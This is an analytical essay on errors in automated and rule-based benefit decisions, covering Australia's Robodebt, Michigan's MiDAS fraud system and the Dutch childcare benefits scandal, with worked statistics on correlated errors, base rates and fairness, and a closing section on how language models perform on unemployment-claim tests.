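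Britain already has some of this information. The legal reform charity JUSTICE reports in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) that tribunals added summary reasons to their decision notices in 2013 so that DWP could learn from them. The notices list the points a PIP tribunal awarded for each activity, such as cooking or washing, and DWP knows who carried out each assessment, so it could find out which activities assessors most often score too low. But DWP told Parliament in January 2024 that feedback from the officials who represent it at hearings stays at local level, and that it had no plans to consolidate and publish this feedback. The Board of Veterans' Appeals has gone further. According to GAO, it is developing a monthly report to show judges which of their decisions the court returned.

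Reason codes matter even more when one fault affects many people. A tribunal usually corrects only the case in front of it. Australian tribunal members, for example, ruled against Robodebt's income averaging in individual cases, but the government kept using it on others. If a code identified a faulty rule or summary, the agency could search for everyone else the fault had affected, including people who never appealed.

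Agencies could also set alerts for sudden changes in refusals, reconsiderations and appeals. PIP figures would have triggered several in 2026. The share of assessed new claims that led to an award fell from 50% to 44% in a year, and new appeals rose by 52%. Neither change proves that decisions got worse. The award rate may have fallen because claims became weaker, and DWP had cleared 42% more reconsiderations than a year earlier, which allowed more people to appeal. An audit of a few hundred recent refusals would help show whether decisions had also got worse.

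An unexplained improvement deserves the same attention. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, one type of error fell from about 20% of all recorded errors to 4% in a single year, and officials did not know why.

An agency that relied only on tribunal results would detect a faulty tool too late. If an office used such a tool to refuse 5,000 asylum claims a month, it would refuse about 80,000 people before an appeal of average length ended. Refusal rates are available within days, so an agency that watched them could start auditing in the first month.

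## One faulty rule applied to everyone: Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system

Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from about 433,000 current and former benefit recipients without a proper legal basis. It calculated all of these debts, at least in part, by averaging a person's pay over a longer period and assuming that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. This required only data-matching and division, not AI. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest compensation, put the debts at A$1.763 billion or more, of which the government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 people.

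### How averaging creates a debt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so claimants report their earnings every two weeks. The tax office has employers' figures for the whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, explains how the Department of Human Services compared the two:

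1. It took the pay that employers had reported to the tax office for the year.
2. It divided that pay evenly among the fortnights, so that each got one 26th.
3. It compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the averaged figure was higher, it asked her for evidence that she had not under-reported.
5. If she did not provide it, the department demanded repayment.

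Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then loses her job, claims a benefit from January to June and correctly reports that she is earning nothing.

| | Actual pay per fortnight | Averaged pay per fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |

Suppose also, for simplicity, that her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. On an imaginary income of A$1,000, she would have been due only A$50. She owes nothing, but the department concludes that it overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The 10% penalty that it routinely added brings the bill to A$6,435.

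This error is systematic because people tend to claim benefits when their earnings are low. An average over the year therefore usually overstates what they earned while claiming. Deanna Amato, for example, worked full-time for half the tax year and then claimed a student benefit for the other half. Her test case led the government to admit in 2019 that it had acted unlawfully.

Steady incomes were also rare. An expert report for the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, examined recipients who had earnings. According to an Austaxpolicy article by the report's author, no more than 10% of those on any payment studied had a stable income over the year, and the figure for youth payments was under 3%. More than 90% of the others had periods when their income was over A$100 a fortnight above or below their average.

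### Leaving recipients to disprove the debt

Before Robodebt, Human Services compared tax and benefit records mainly to choose cases for investigation. A compliance officer examined the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked recipients and their employers for more information, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech by an Australian judge (Kyrou, 2024). Staff reviewed about 20,000 such files for each year.

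Robodebt started with 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, far too many for staff to investigate. The Royal Commission's report, quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, describes how the department instead made recipients go online and explain pay from up to five years earlier. Nobody had told them at the time to keep records for this purpose. If they did not reply or could not explain the difference, the department averaged their income and raised a debt.

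Replying could be difficult. Moynihan reports in *Robodebt* that the letters gave no phone number and did not say when the supposed overpayments had occurred. On the website, people who clicked "Next" without reading a legalistic page to the end unknowingly admitted the overpayment and agreed to repay it.

An agency can reasonably ask a new claimant for evidence about her own life, since she usually knows most about it. That argument is much weaker for old wages, because employers had payroll records and the department had legal powers to request them. A recipient's silence is also weak evidence of what she earned, because she may have moved house, lost her payslips or not understood the letter. Averaging alone would have produced only a false suspicion about the woman in the example, but the department turned it into a false debt by treating her failure to reply as proof.

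### Which debts were unlawful and which were wrong

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court declared some Robodebts invalid for benefits that depended on fortnightly income. A debt was invalid if the government had assumed that someone earned more in a fortnight than they reported, had relied solely on averaged tax data, and had no other evidence for the assumption, such as evidence of steady pay.

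An invalid debt could still be for the right amount. Suppose a man earned A$1,000 every fortnight but reported A$600. Averaging would give his true income, and he would have been overpaid, but the debt would be invalid if the department had no evidence that his pay was steady. An official who worked from payslips, as the law allowed, could still misread one and demand too much.

The roughly 648,000 people in the class action can be divided into four groups using figures from the Federal Court of Australia's summary of its judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

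| Basis of the debt | People |
|---|---|
| Averaging, and the government collected money | 381,000 |
| Averaging, and the government collected nothing | 52,000 |
| Recalculated, and the person had paid more than she owed | 13,000 |
| Other debts based on payslips, bank statements or similar evidence | 202,000 |

The last row suggests that many people with a discrepancy did owe something, so it would be wrong to say that all 433,000 people with averaged debts owed nothing. But the table can't be used to calculate an error rate for those debts, because people who could find their payslips may have differed from those who could not, and the four groups exclude anyone whose payslips cleared them before the department raised a debt.

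Nobody has measured how many of the averaged debts were wrong. The closest figure comes from the department's pilot, which began in 2015. The Royal Commission concluded that if the full scheme went the same way, 60% of the planned interventions would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they came from averaging. This forecast was available before most of the debts existed. The income data also suggest that accurate averages were uncommon.

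A limit on outcome errors alone would have allowed the man's debt, because the amount was right. The court objected that the government had no adequate evidence for the debt. An agency therefore has to establish that its method is lawful before considering how accurate it is.

### What officials knew, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging may be inconsistent with social security law |
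| March 2015 | A cabinet committee approves the scheme |
| September 2016 | The department launches the online system |
| January 2017 | The department pauses the system after public criticism |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, rules that averaging cannot prove a debt |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government, finds the system consistent with the law, and it resumes |
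| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, says that aspects of averaging break the law |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts solely from averaged income |

Neither approval in this timeline is good evidence that the scheme looked sound. The proposal that went to the cabinet committee did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that the way income was assessed would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they were preparing the proposal, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated.

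In 2021, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later obtained thousands of documents, many of them unavailable in the court case. These contained more evidence that some officials knew, though much of the scheme's history still fits his description.

The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, when its faults became apparent. About four-fifths of the reviews took place after that point. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government cites 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the two later versions of the programme.

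### Why 431 tribunal decisions did not stop it

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 its first tier made 431 decisions questioning the use of averaging, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case. The 431 decisions amount to about one for every 1,000 people with an unlawful debt. The tribunal's reasons were much more informative than the number of debts it overturned, because the same fault kept coming up in them. The number alone would have made the problem look tiny.

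But first-tier hearings were private, and the tribunal did not publish the decisions. A recipient in Perth could not learn that someone in Sydney had won with the same argument, and another tribunal member might not know either. The department did not tell them and kept averaging incomes.

The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions, but departmental lawyers found no legal error to challenge. One recommendation against appealing, from May 2018, gave the further reason that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

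The department argued in its defence that tribunal members disagreed about averaging. They did, and first-tier decisions did not bind the department in other cases. That was a good reason to seek an authoritative ruling, but the department did not seek one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes Murphy's conclusion that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the decisions or appealing them to a court.

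The manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission that the branch's 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 decisions per person per year. The branch needed only a way to flag decisions that rejected the method used for thousands of other debts.

In his speech, Kyrou describes how a bill for a replacement tribunal would address this. The new tribunal would have to publish decisions with significant legal conclusions and tell ministers about faults that recur across its cases. A senior panel could also issue guidance that other members must consider. Kyrou thinks these and other measures would together prevent another Robodebt, but concedes that a department could avoid a ruling from the panel by offering to settle the case.

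### Compensation up to 2026

The government cancelled the averaged debts and promised to refund what it had collected. A first class action settlement added A$112 million. After the Royal Commission's documents came out, two members of the class action sought to reopen that settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million. Up to A$475 million of this is for compensation, and the rest is for legal and administrative costs.

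About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). They can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for people who paid money they did not lawfully owe. People who paid nothing, or who owed at least as much as they paid, get A$1,000, but only if they can show that the debt harmed them. People whose debts never involved income averaging get nothing. The settlement also covers some relatives who developed a recognised psychiatric illness because of a death that a Robodebt helped to cause.

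Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a government page updated in October 2026, says fixed payments should arrive by March 2027 and individual ones from mid-2028. Some people will therefore be paid more than ten years after receiving a debt notice.

The New Daily puts the cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. That total probably includes the cancelled debts, since those debts (A$1.763 billion) and the two settlements add up to about A$2.42 billion. In 2015 the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, of which Robodebt was the main part.

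### Michigan inferred fraud from silence

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake but drew a more serious conclusion from it, that people had committed fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse more than 40,000 people. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) describes the process, relying partly on a court opinion that drew on the claimants' allegations.

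MiDAS averaged a claimant's earnings over a quarter to get a weekly income. Someone who worked for six weeks and then honestly reported no pay for the next seven would appear to have lied. The system then put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account, with ten days to answer. Because it searched up to six years back, many of these people had stopped claiming and had no reason to log in. The agency did not write, email or phone to tell them about the questionnaire. If a claimant did not answer, or answered yes to one of the questions, the system recorded that they had committed fraud.

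Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and neither an averaged income nor an unanswered questionnaire can establish that. Even a claimant who had been overpaid might have made an innocent mistake. The agency still demanded up to four times the original benefit, plus interest. Most people learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal period had ended, so appeals were an even weaker check than in Australia.

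A later review of more than 22,000 of MiDAS's fraud findings concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. Gilman attributes the review to the agency itself, while the court opinion she quotes attributes it to the state's Auditor General. The 93% is a share of the fraud findings reviewed, not of all unemployment claims. Some of the people wrongly accused of fraud may still have been overpaid.

If each finding concerned a different person, the reviewed cases were a little over half of the total. The error rate may have been lower among the other accusations, but even if all of those were right, the roughly 20,000 false findings in the review would mean that about half of all accusations were wrong.

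In 2017 Michigan passed a law requiring human involvement in fraud findings, and the state refunded US$20.8 million. A class action over the false accusations ended in a US$20 million settlement in 2024. A second class action, for people who had to repay benefits before their appeals ended, led to a US$55 million settlement that was awaiting final approval in April 2025.

### The same average with a much worse tail

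The errors of Robodebt and MiDAS were common-cause errors, and an average error rate is a poor guide to the risk of those.

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one case makes a mistake in another no more likely, the agency can expect 2,000 wrong decisions. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically strays from that average, is:

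√(100,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 44

The agency can therefore expect about 2,000 errors, give or take 44. Suppose instead that all the decisions depend on one rule, which has a 2% chance of containing a fault that makes every decision wrong.

| | Independent errors | One possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong decisions | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Standard deviation | 44 | 14,000 |
| What happens | Between about 1,910 and 2,090 errors in 95 years out of 100 | No errors with 98% probability; 100,000 errors with 2% probability |

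Both arrangements would meet a 2% limit on the average error rate. But in the shared-fault case, the agency will never see an error rate near 2%. It will most likely see no errors, but that is little evidence about how the next version of the rule will perform. A faulty update, or a change in the law that nobody programs into the system, could make every decision wrong the following year.

Real errors usually fall somewhere between these extremes. If *n* is the number of decisions, *p* the error rate and ρ the correlation between errors in any two decisions (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always occur together), then:

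standard deviation = √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ))

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 44 to about 1,400. Officials' errors are correlated too, because officials share manuals, training and targets. When the Home Office limited asylum interviews to two hours, it created a possible common cause of error without using any software. But officials can read the same instruction differently, or notice that it makes no sense for the person in front of them. The woman with no earnings could have shown her last payslip to a compliance officer, who might then have closed the case.

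### Finding the fault and correcting it everywhere

A small sample can expose a shared fault, as with the automated letters to veterans' families. If a fault makes the decision wrong on every claim from a group that makes up 1% of the caseload, a random sample of 200 decisions has an 87% chance of including at least one of those claims. But Robodebt's reviewers would have missed the fault if they had checked only whether the computer had divided by 26 correctly.

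Once the Australian government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could correct the debts in bulk. By the time of the first settlement, it had refunded A$707.9 million, or about 94% of what it had collected.

Bulk correction also has drawbacks. The government reduced every debt that involved averaging to zero, including any that people owed, so the faulty method also cost it money it might have recovered lawfully. Refunds could not undo the years people had spent in hardship or fear of debt collectors, and some had died by then.

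In Australia, too, lawyers, staff, charities and tribunal members had all raised the problem by early 2017. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions and consider creating a body to audit them. An auditor would probably have quickly found the fault in averaging. But the department's own pilot had already produced evidence of it, so the auditor would also have needed the power to halt the debts, or a duty to report publicly to someone who had that power.

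## False accusations of fraud: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and later risk scores

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which many people know as the case of a racist algorithm, also involved strict rules and decisions made by officials. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority scored benefit applications with a self-learning model, and for more than four of those years the model treated not being Dutch as a sign of risk. Officials also investigated families in groups, took back a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, and labelled parents as fraudsters on weak evidence. The highest administrative court upheld the strict rules until October 2019. Limiting the model's error rate alone would not have prevented most of this.

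The lower house of the Dutch parliament, the Tweede Kamer, investigated the scandal twice. *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) sets out what ministers and senior officials knew, and *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) examines the scandal's causes and the software.

The benefit dates from 2005 and covers part of parents' childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance, so it often has to correct the amount later. Parents on low incomes get the largest payments, so they face the largest repayment demands when something goes wrong.

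### A model rushed into use over a weekend

The tax authority originally wanted a model to find applications likely to contain mistakes before it paid out any money. In April 2013 a television programme reported that Bulgarians had been defrauding the Dutch benefits system. Under political pressure, officials finished the model, tested it and put it into use within four days.

Experienced staff chose the indicators, and nobody tested whether they predicted anything. The consultancy Deloitte supplied a statistical method for weighing them all at once, and the model learned from past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. The model only scored applications and did not refuse any. Staff then checked the highest-scoring ones by hand and could ask for more documents.

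The model used nationality as an indicator from April 2014 to October 2018, according to *Toeslaggerelateerde CAF-zaken* (2020), a report by the government's internal auditors, Auditdienst Rijk. Parents do not have to be Dutch to get the benefit, and the privacy regulator called this use of nationality discriminatory. In 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data. The model also used the age of a person's citizen number, which shows whether they immigrated.

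Alongside the model, the tax authority used a much simpler filter that selected anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year in benefits. It had borrowed the idea from its checks on sales tax, but among parents claiming childcare benefit, the filter selected those with the lowest incomes.

Nobody knows how often the model flagged families who had done nothing wrong. The 2024 inquiry by the Tweede Kamer could not reconstruct how the model worked because the finance ministry did not supply the results of its runs. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) concludes that the model amounted to racial profiling, but describes the model as a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and does not blame it for all the harm.

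### Group investigations and the 80/20 assumption

In 2013 the tax authority also set up a team to pursue intermediaries who organised fraud, such as crooked agencies that match parents with childminders. Auditdienst Rijk counted 149 cases handled by the team, involving about 9,700 people. Every case began with a tip or another signal about an intermediary. The team used the risk model's scores to supplement signals it had already received, but not to choose its cases.

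Once officials suspected an agency, they could treat all its customers as suspects. About 1,300 people lost a benefit before anyone had examined their individual claims. The law allowed the tax authority only to suspend payments, and only after considering each case. But its computer system could not suspend payments, so staff stopped them altogether. The junior minister responsible, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2019), told parliament that this did not excuse breaking the law.

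In the best-known case, CAF 11, investigators concluded that the childminding agency had not committed fraud, but the tax authority still treated the agency's customers as suspects. Staff generally demanded every invoice and proof of payment for two years, and when documents were missing, they often did not say which ones.

Internal documents from the period refer to a ratio of 80% to 20%. The Dutch State Secretary for Finance explained that officials thought the approach was justified in 80% of cases, "the bad", while the other 20%, "the good", would suffer from it. Officials knew they could wrongly stop someone's benefit. Some had doubts, and officials intended to keep the "good" group small.

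The 2020 inquiry by the Tweede Kamer found that the ratio was an assumption unsupported by figures. In 2015 senior officials listed the problem as something to tell ministers about. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared, and the inquiry found no record of the outcome. Both accounts describe the ratio as a rough belief about groups of parents, rather than a quota that investigators had to meet.

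Officials had in effect written down that they would tolerate a 20% error rate. If that rate had been accurate, about 1,900 of the 9,700 people would have been innocent. But nobody measured the actual rate or planned a remedy for the people wrongly accused.

Parents' objections offer a partial check. In CAF 11, 247 of the 309 people objected, and 49% of those won at least one objection. That is about 39% of everyone in the case, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only 20% were innocent. In the other cases, only 15% objected and 41% of those succeeded, which is 6% of everyone involved. The auditors warn that these records are incomplete. They also found that about 60% of the successful CAF 11 objectors whose files they examined had sent in documents during the objection stage that officials had requested earlier.

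### Small mistakes and the fraud label

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €15,000 a year. The benefit covers €12,000, and she should pay the remaining €3,000 but manages only €2,000. One proportionate response would be to reduce the benefit in line with what she actually spent:

€12,000 × 14,000 / 15,000 = €11,200

She would then owe €800. Under the all-or-nothing approach, the tax authority demanded the full €12,000, although she had already spent it on childcare. A missing signature could have the same effect.

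The law did not require this. In 2009 the government's own lawyer advised the tax authority that it could set a lower benefit and should assess each case individually, though he thought a case could be made for the strict approach. The tax authority chose the strict approach and took it to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which did not object. Officials then treated the rulings as proof that they had no alternative. In December 2012 a junior minister wanted to collect only the unpaid contribution from one group of parents, but after another such ruling his staff advised against it, and he gave way.

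The court abandoned this reading on 23 October 2019. Until then, appeals did not reliably show how many parents the tax authority had wronged, because the judges made the same mistake. A target based on the reversal rate would have rewarded the tax authority for following the court's reading.

The tax authority also labelled some parents "intent or gross negligence", which meant they had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments. For the mother in the example, that would be €500 a month. If she fell behind, the tax authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home. Other parents could ask for a repayment plan that fitted their income, and the tax authority would generally stop collecting from them after two years.

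Between 2012 and 2019 the tax authority gave this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. A later government review of a sample found it unjustified in 94% of cases by the standards of 2020. That figure includes cases where officials had recorded or explained their reasons badly, so it is not the share of people proved innocent. Still, an accusation of intent needs evidence, and officials mostly could not show any. In February 2016 an internal memo proposed giving the label automatically, without any check, to parents who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The 2020 inquiry could not establish whether anyone carried this out.

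### What the inquiries blame on software

| Part of the scandal | Who made the choice | Role of software |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting applications for extra checks | Officials, who picked the indicators | The model ranked applications, partly by nationality |
| Group investigations | Officials, acting on signals about agencies | Scores added information; the payment system could stop payments but not suspend them |
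| All-or-nothing recovery | The tax authority, with the court's approval | No part in choosing the rule |
| Fraud label | Staff, following an internal instruction | No documented part |

In 2020 an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives blamed the legislature, the tax authority and the courts. Its report briefly describes the model and cites the privacy regulator's finding of discrimination, but the inquiry did not investigate the model because risk profiles were outside its scope. The 2024 inquiry covered risk profiles. One of its six conclusions concerns the use of personal data to fight fraud, while the other five concern badly designed laws, the treatment of mistakes as fraud, weak legal protection, budget decisions, and MPs who pushed for harsher enforcement.

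A funding condition added to the pressure on the tax authority. In 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, provided it recovered the same amount each year by reducing benefit payments that people were not entitled to.

The model made poor and foreign families more likely to be checked, and the all-or-nothing rule could turn any mistake a check found into a ruinous debt. Because the model was meant to find mistakes, a more accurate one could have done more harm.

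CAF 11 shows that accuracy means little when the rule itself is wrong. After investigating, officials stopped at least one benefit for 280 of the 309 people, or 91%. Auditdienst Rijk inferred that most of these parents had no right to the benefit under the law as the court then read it. Yet the advisory committee concluded that the prejudiced approach had wronged most of them. Reviewers who checked the decisions against the rules of the time would have found few errors.

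### Why most flags for a rare offence are wrong

Even under fair rules, a fraud score can flag more honest families than fraudulent ones when fraud is rare. If 100,000 families claim a benefit and 1% of them commit fraud, a score that catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest families will flag 900 fraudulent families and 4,950 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
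| Fraud | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |

The score sorts 95% of families correctly, but of the 5,850 it flags, only 900, or 15%, have committed fraud. Honest families are so much more common that the 5% of them flagged by mistake outnumber the fraudsters flagged correctly.

If *b* is the share of families who commit fraud (the base rate), *c* the share of fraud the score catches, and *f* the share of honest families it flags, then:

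share of flags that are right = *b* × *c* / (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

By the same formula, the 80/20 assumption would hold for this score only if about 18% of all families were committing fraud. If the true share were 1%, the assumption would require a score that wrongly flagged no more than about 0.2% of honest families, or one in 440.

Mistakes are more common than fraud, so a score used to find mistakes can be right much more often. Suppose 10% of families have made an error on their forms, and the score again catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 13,500 families, two-thirds of which have made an error. But if only one in ten of those errors is deliberate, about 900 of the flagged families are fraudsters, and treating the whole list as fraudsters would be wrong 93% of the time. According to the 2024 inquiry, the Dutch tax authority took a model meant for finding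 errors and used it to fight fraud.

Another Dutch system, SyRI, looked for fraud by combining records from many public bodies. It gave points for unlikely combinations, such as claiming to live alone but using a lot of water. Most of these can have innocent explanations, and analysts tried to remove false alarms before passing names to investigators. The government used SyRI in five projects between 2015 and 2019, and the Tweede Kamer reports that none of them produced a lead worth investigating. A court found that the system did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life.

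### A polite letter or a stopped payment

A 5% rate of false flags may be acceptable or outrageous, depending on how the agency treats the people it flags. Suppose it sends each of the 4,950 honest families a clear letter asking for one document, and keeps paying them while it waits. If replying takes an hour, these families spend 4,950 hours altogether. Many people would accept that burden to catch 900 frauds.

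Suppose the agency stops payments of €1,000 a month and needs three months to clear each family. It would withhold almost €15 million from people who have done nothing wrong. Some would lose their childcare place, and perhaps then their job, so paying the arrears later would not repair all the damage.

A letter is a mild measure only if the consequences of not replying are also mild. If 10% of the honest families do not reply and the agency treats silence as proof, 495 honest families will lose their benefit. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system both imposed debts on people who did not answer messages.

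An agency could therefore set one limit for flags and a much lower one for wrongful refusals. Suppose it may wrongly stop payments to no more than 0.1% of honest families, which here means 99. The score flags 4,950 honest families, so investigators can wrongly stop at most 2% of those who reach them:

5% × 2% = 0.1%

If investigators accepted the score without checking it, the rate would be 5%, or 50 times the limit. The 2% therefore requires a real investigation by someone who can clear people. In CAF 11, staff assumed that something was wrong and only had to prove it. Those handling objections were told in an official document that they could probably grant nothing.

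### Unequal errors between groups

A system can meet an overall limit on its error rate and still have a much higher rate for some people. The Dutch tax authority found large differences between the families in its highest-risk selection and other claimants.

| | Highest-risk selection | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Not Dutch | 21% | 4.5% |
| Household income under €20,000 | 82% | 7% |
| Single | 87% | 14% |

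These figures show who was flagged, but not how many flags were wrong. The government said the pattern arose partly because people on low incomes get the largest benefits, and that it could not rule out bias. To test for bias, the tax authority would have had to check a random sample of families in each group and count how many honest ones the model had flagged. Previously flagged families were a poor sample, because repeated checks on the same people uncover more of their mistakes and can train a model to keep selecting them.

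Equal treatment can also mean either equal error rates or equally accurate flags, and a score generally can't provide both when groups have different fraud rates. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 families, with fraud rates of 1% and 3%, and the score catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest families in both. In the first group it flags 90 fraudsters and 495 honest families, so 15% of its flags are right. In the second it flags 270 fraudsters and 485 honest families, so 36% are right.

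The agency would have to cut false flags in the first group to about 1.6% of honest families to make flags equally reliable in both groups while still catching 90% of fraud. An honest family in the second group would then be three times as likely to face an investigation. A rule that demands "equal error rates" therefore leaves the agency free to choose the measure that suits it. The share of honest families flagged seems better, because it measures the risk to someone who has done nothing wrong.

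Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model for welfare applications, called Smart Check, which used 15 characteristics and excluded nationality, gender and age. In early tests, the model still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers reduced the gap by changing how much weight the model gave to different past cases. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project in June 2025.

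The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. The bias reappeared, but this time the model wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding real problems, and the city abandoned it.

A trial of that size provides little evidence about small groups. Suppose a trial produced 80 false flags, divided between two equally large groups that the model treated alike. Chance alone could give one group 49 and the other 31, making the model look heavily biased. Chance could also hide a real bias. Checking a limit on each group's error rate therefore requires a much larger sample than checking a limit on the overall rate.

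In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An advance is a loan for people who cannot wait about five weeks for their first payment, so even a short investigation can leave someone without money for food. In December 2024, the Guardian reported on an internal fairness analysis obtained by the charity Public Law Project. DWP's analysts had found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model selected.

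Unlike Amsterdam, DWP kept using its model, and replied that the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a person makes the final decision. That answer would be more convincing if DWP had published how often its staff cleared honest claimants in each group, and how long those claimants waited. It had also blacked out which ages and nationalities the model selected more often, and had not analysed differences by race or sex.

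### Compensation for people who were not victims

In 2020 the Dutch cabinet decided to compensate the victims of the scandal. It expected to pay several thousand people, but 44,000 eventually received money. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of them had not been victims, though each had received €30,000 or more (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the scheme and on internal emails and memos.

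The dispute is about whether the tax authority wrote to parents before stopping their benefit. The government treated parents as victims if the authority had not, because they had then had no chance to defend themselves. Officials warned from the start that records showed letters had been sent to many of the parents the government treated as victims. According to NRC's sources, the politicians responsible knew about the records but prevented staff from using them. Government auditors concluded in 2026 that the records were accurate beyond doubt.

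The finance ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings, but said it could not draw a well-founded conclusion about the number without reassessing every file. It explained that many people had assumed at the start that the letter records were incomplete, so the government had decided to believe parents who said they had received nothing. The ministry will not ask anyone to repay the money, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

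If NRC's sources are right, at least 45% of the compensation awards were wrongly granted, at a cost of €600 million or more. But their figure is an insiders' estimate, and a record of a letter proves only that a parent had a chance to respond, not that the tax authority judged her response fairly.

The government's choice was also less foolish than the 45% makes it look. Suppose 24,000 of the 44,000 were real victims, and the records wrongly showed a letter for 2% of them. If officials had refused everyone with a letter on record, they would have avoided 20,000 wrongful grants but turned away 480 people the state had already wronged. They could have avoided much of this dilemma by treating a recorded letter like a mild fraud flag, as a reason to ask questions before deciding on the whole file.

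Wrongful grants can hurt real victims too. Hart van Nederland reports that the ignored warnings helped to delay their compensation. Officials had finished nearly all the full assessments by the end of 2025, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), a government progress report. But many parents are still waiting for additional damages. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one foundation handling these claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 a month so that everyone entitled gets an offer by the end of 2027.

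Independent reviewers could reassess a random sample of 400 awards to estimate, within about five percentage points, how often the ministry paid the wrong people. The reviewers could also sample rejected applications, since a scheme that paid so many people by mistake may also have refused some real victims.

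## How language models perform when tested on claims

Language models can use the letters, medical notes and employers' statements that fixed rules and fraud scores mostly leave out. In published tests, the models usually decide correctly when the file contains every fact they need, but do much worse when a fact is missing. Few studies have compared them with officials on the same files.

### Claims with a missing fact

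Unemployment pay is a good test because eligibility often depends on why someone left her job, which the first forms may not settle. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about Colorado's unemployment rules, using the state labour department's guide for its officials. In 111 of the questions, the facts were enough for an answer. The other 139, or 56%, lacked one to four decisive facts, so the right response was to defer, which means saying that the claim can't be decided without more information.

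In one example, an employer permanently cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, and she quits within a week. The usual local rate for the job is $32 to $38. She seems to have had a good reason to leave, but officials in Colorado must also consider whether she objected to the cut, and whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only hers. The example doesn't include either of these details.

The researchers tested four systems current at the end of 2025. Each could look up the same statutes, regulations and official guidance. The table shows how often they answered correctly, first with a basic prompt and then with detailed instructions to check each legal requirement and defer if something critical was missing.

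| System | Complete cases, basic prompt | Incomplete cases, basic prompt | Complete cases, detailed instructions | Incomplete cases, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 (OpenAI) | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
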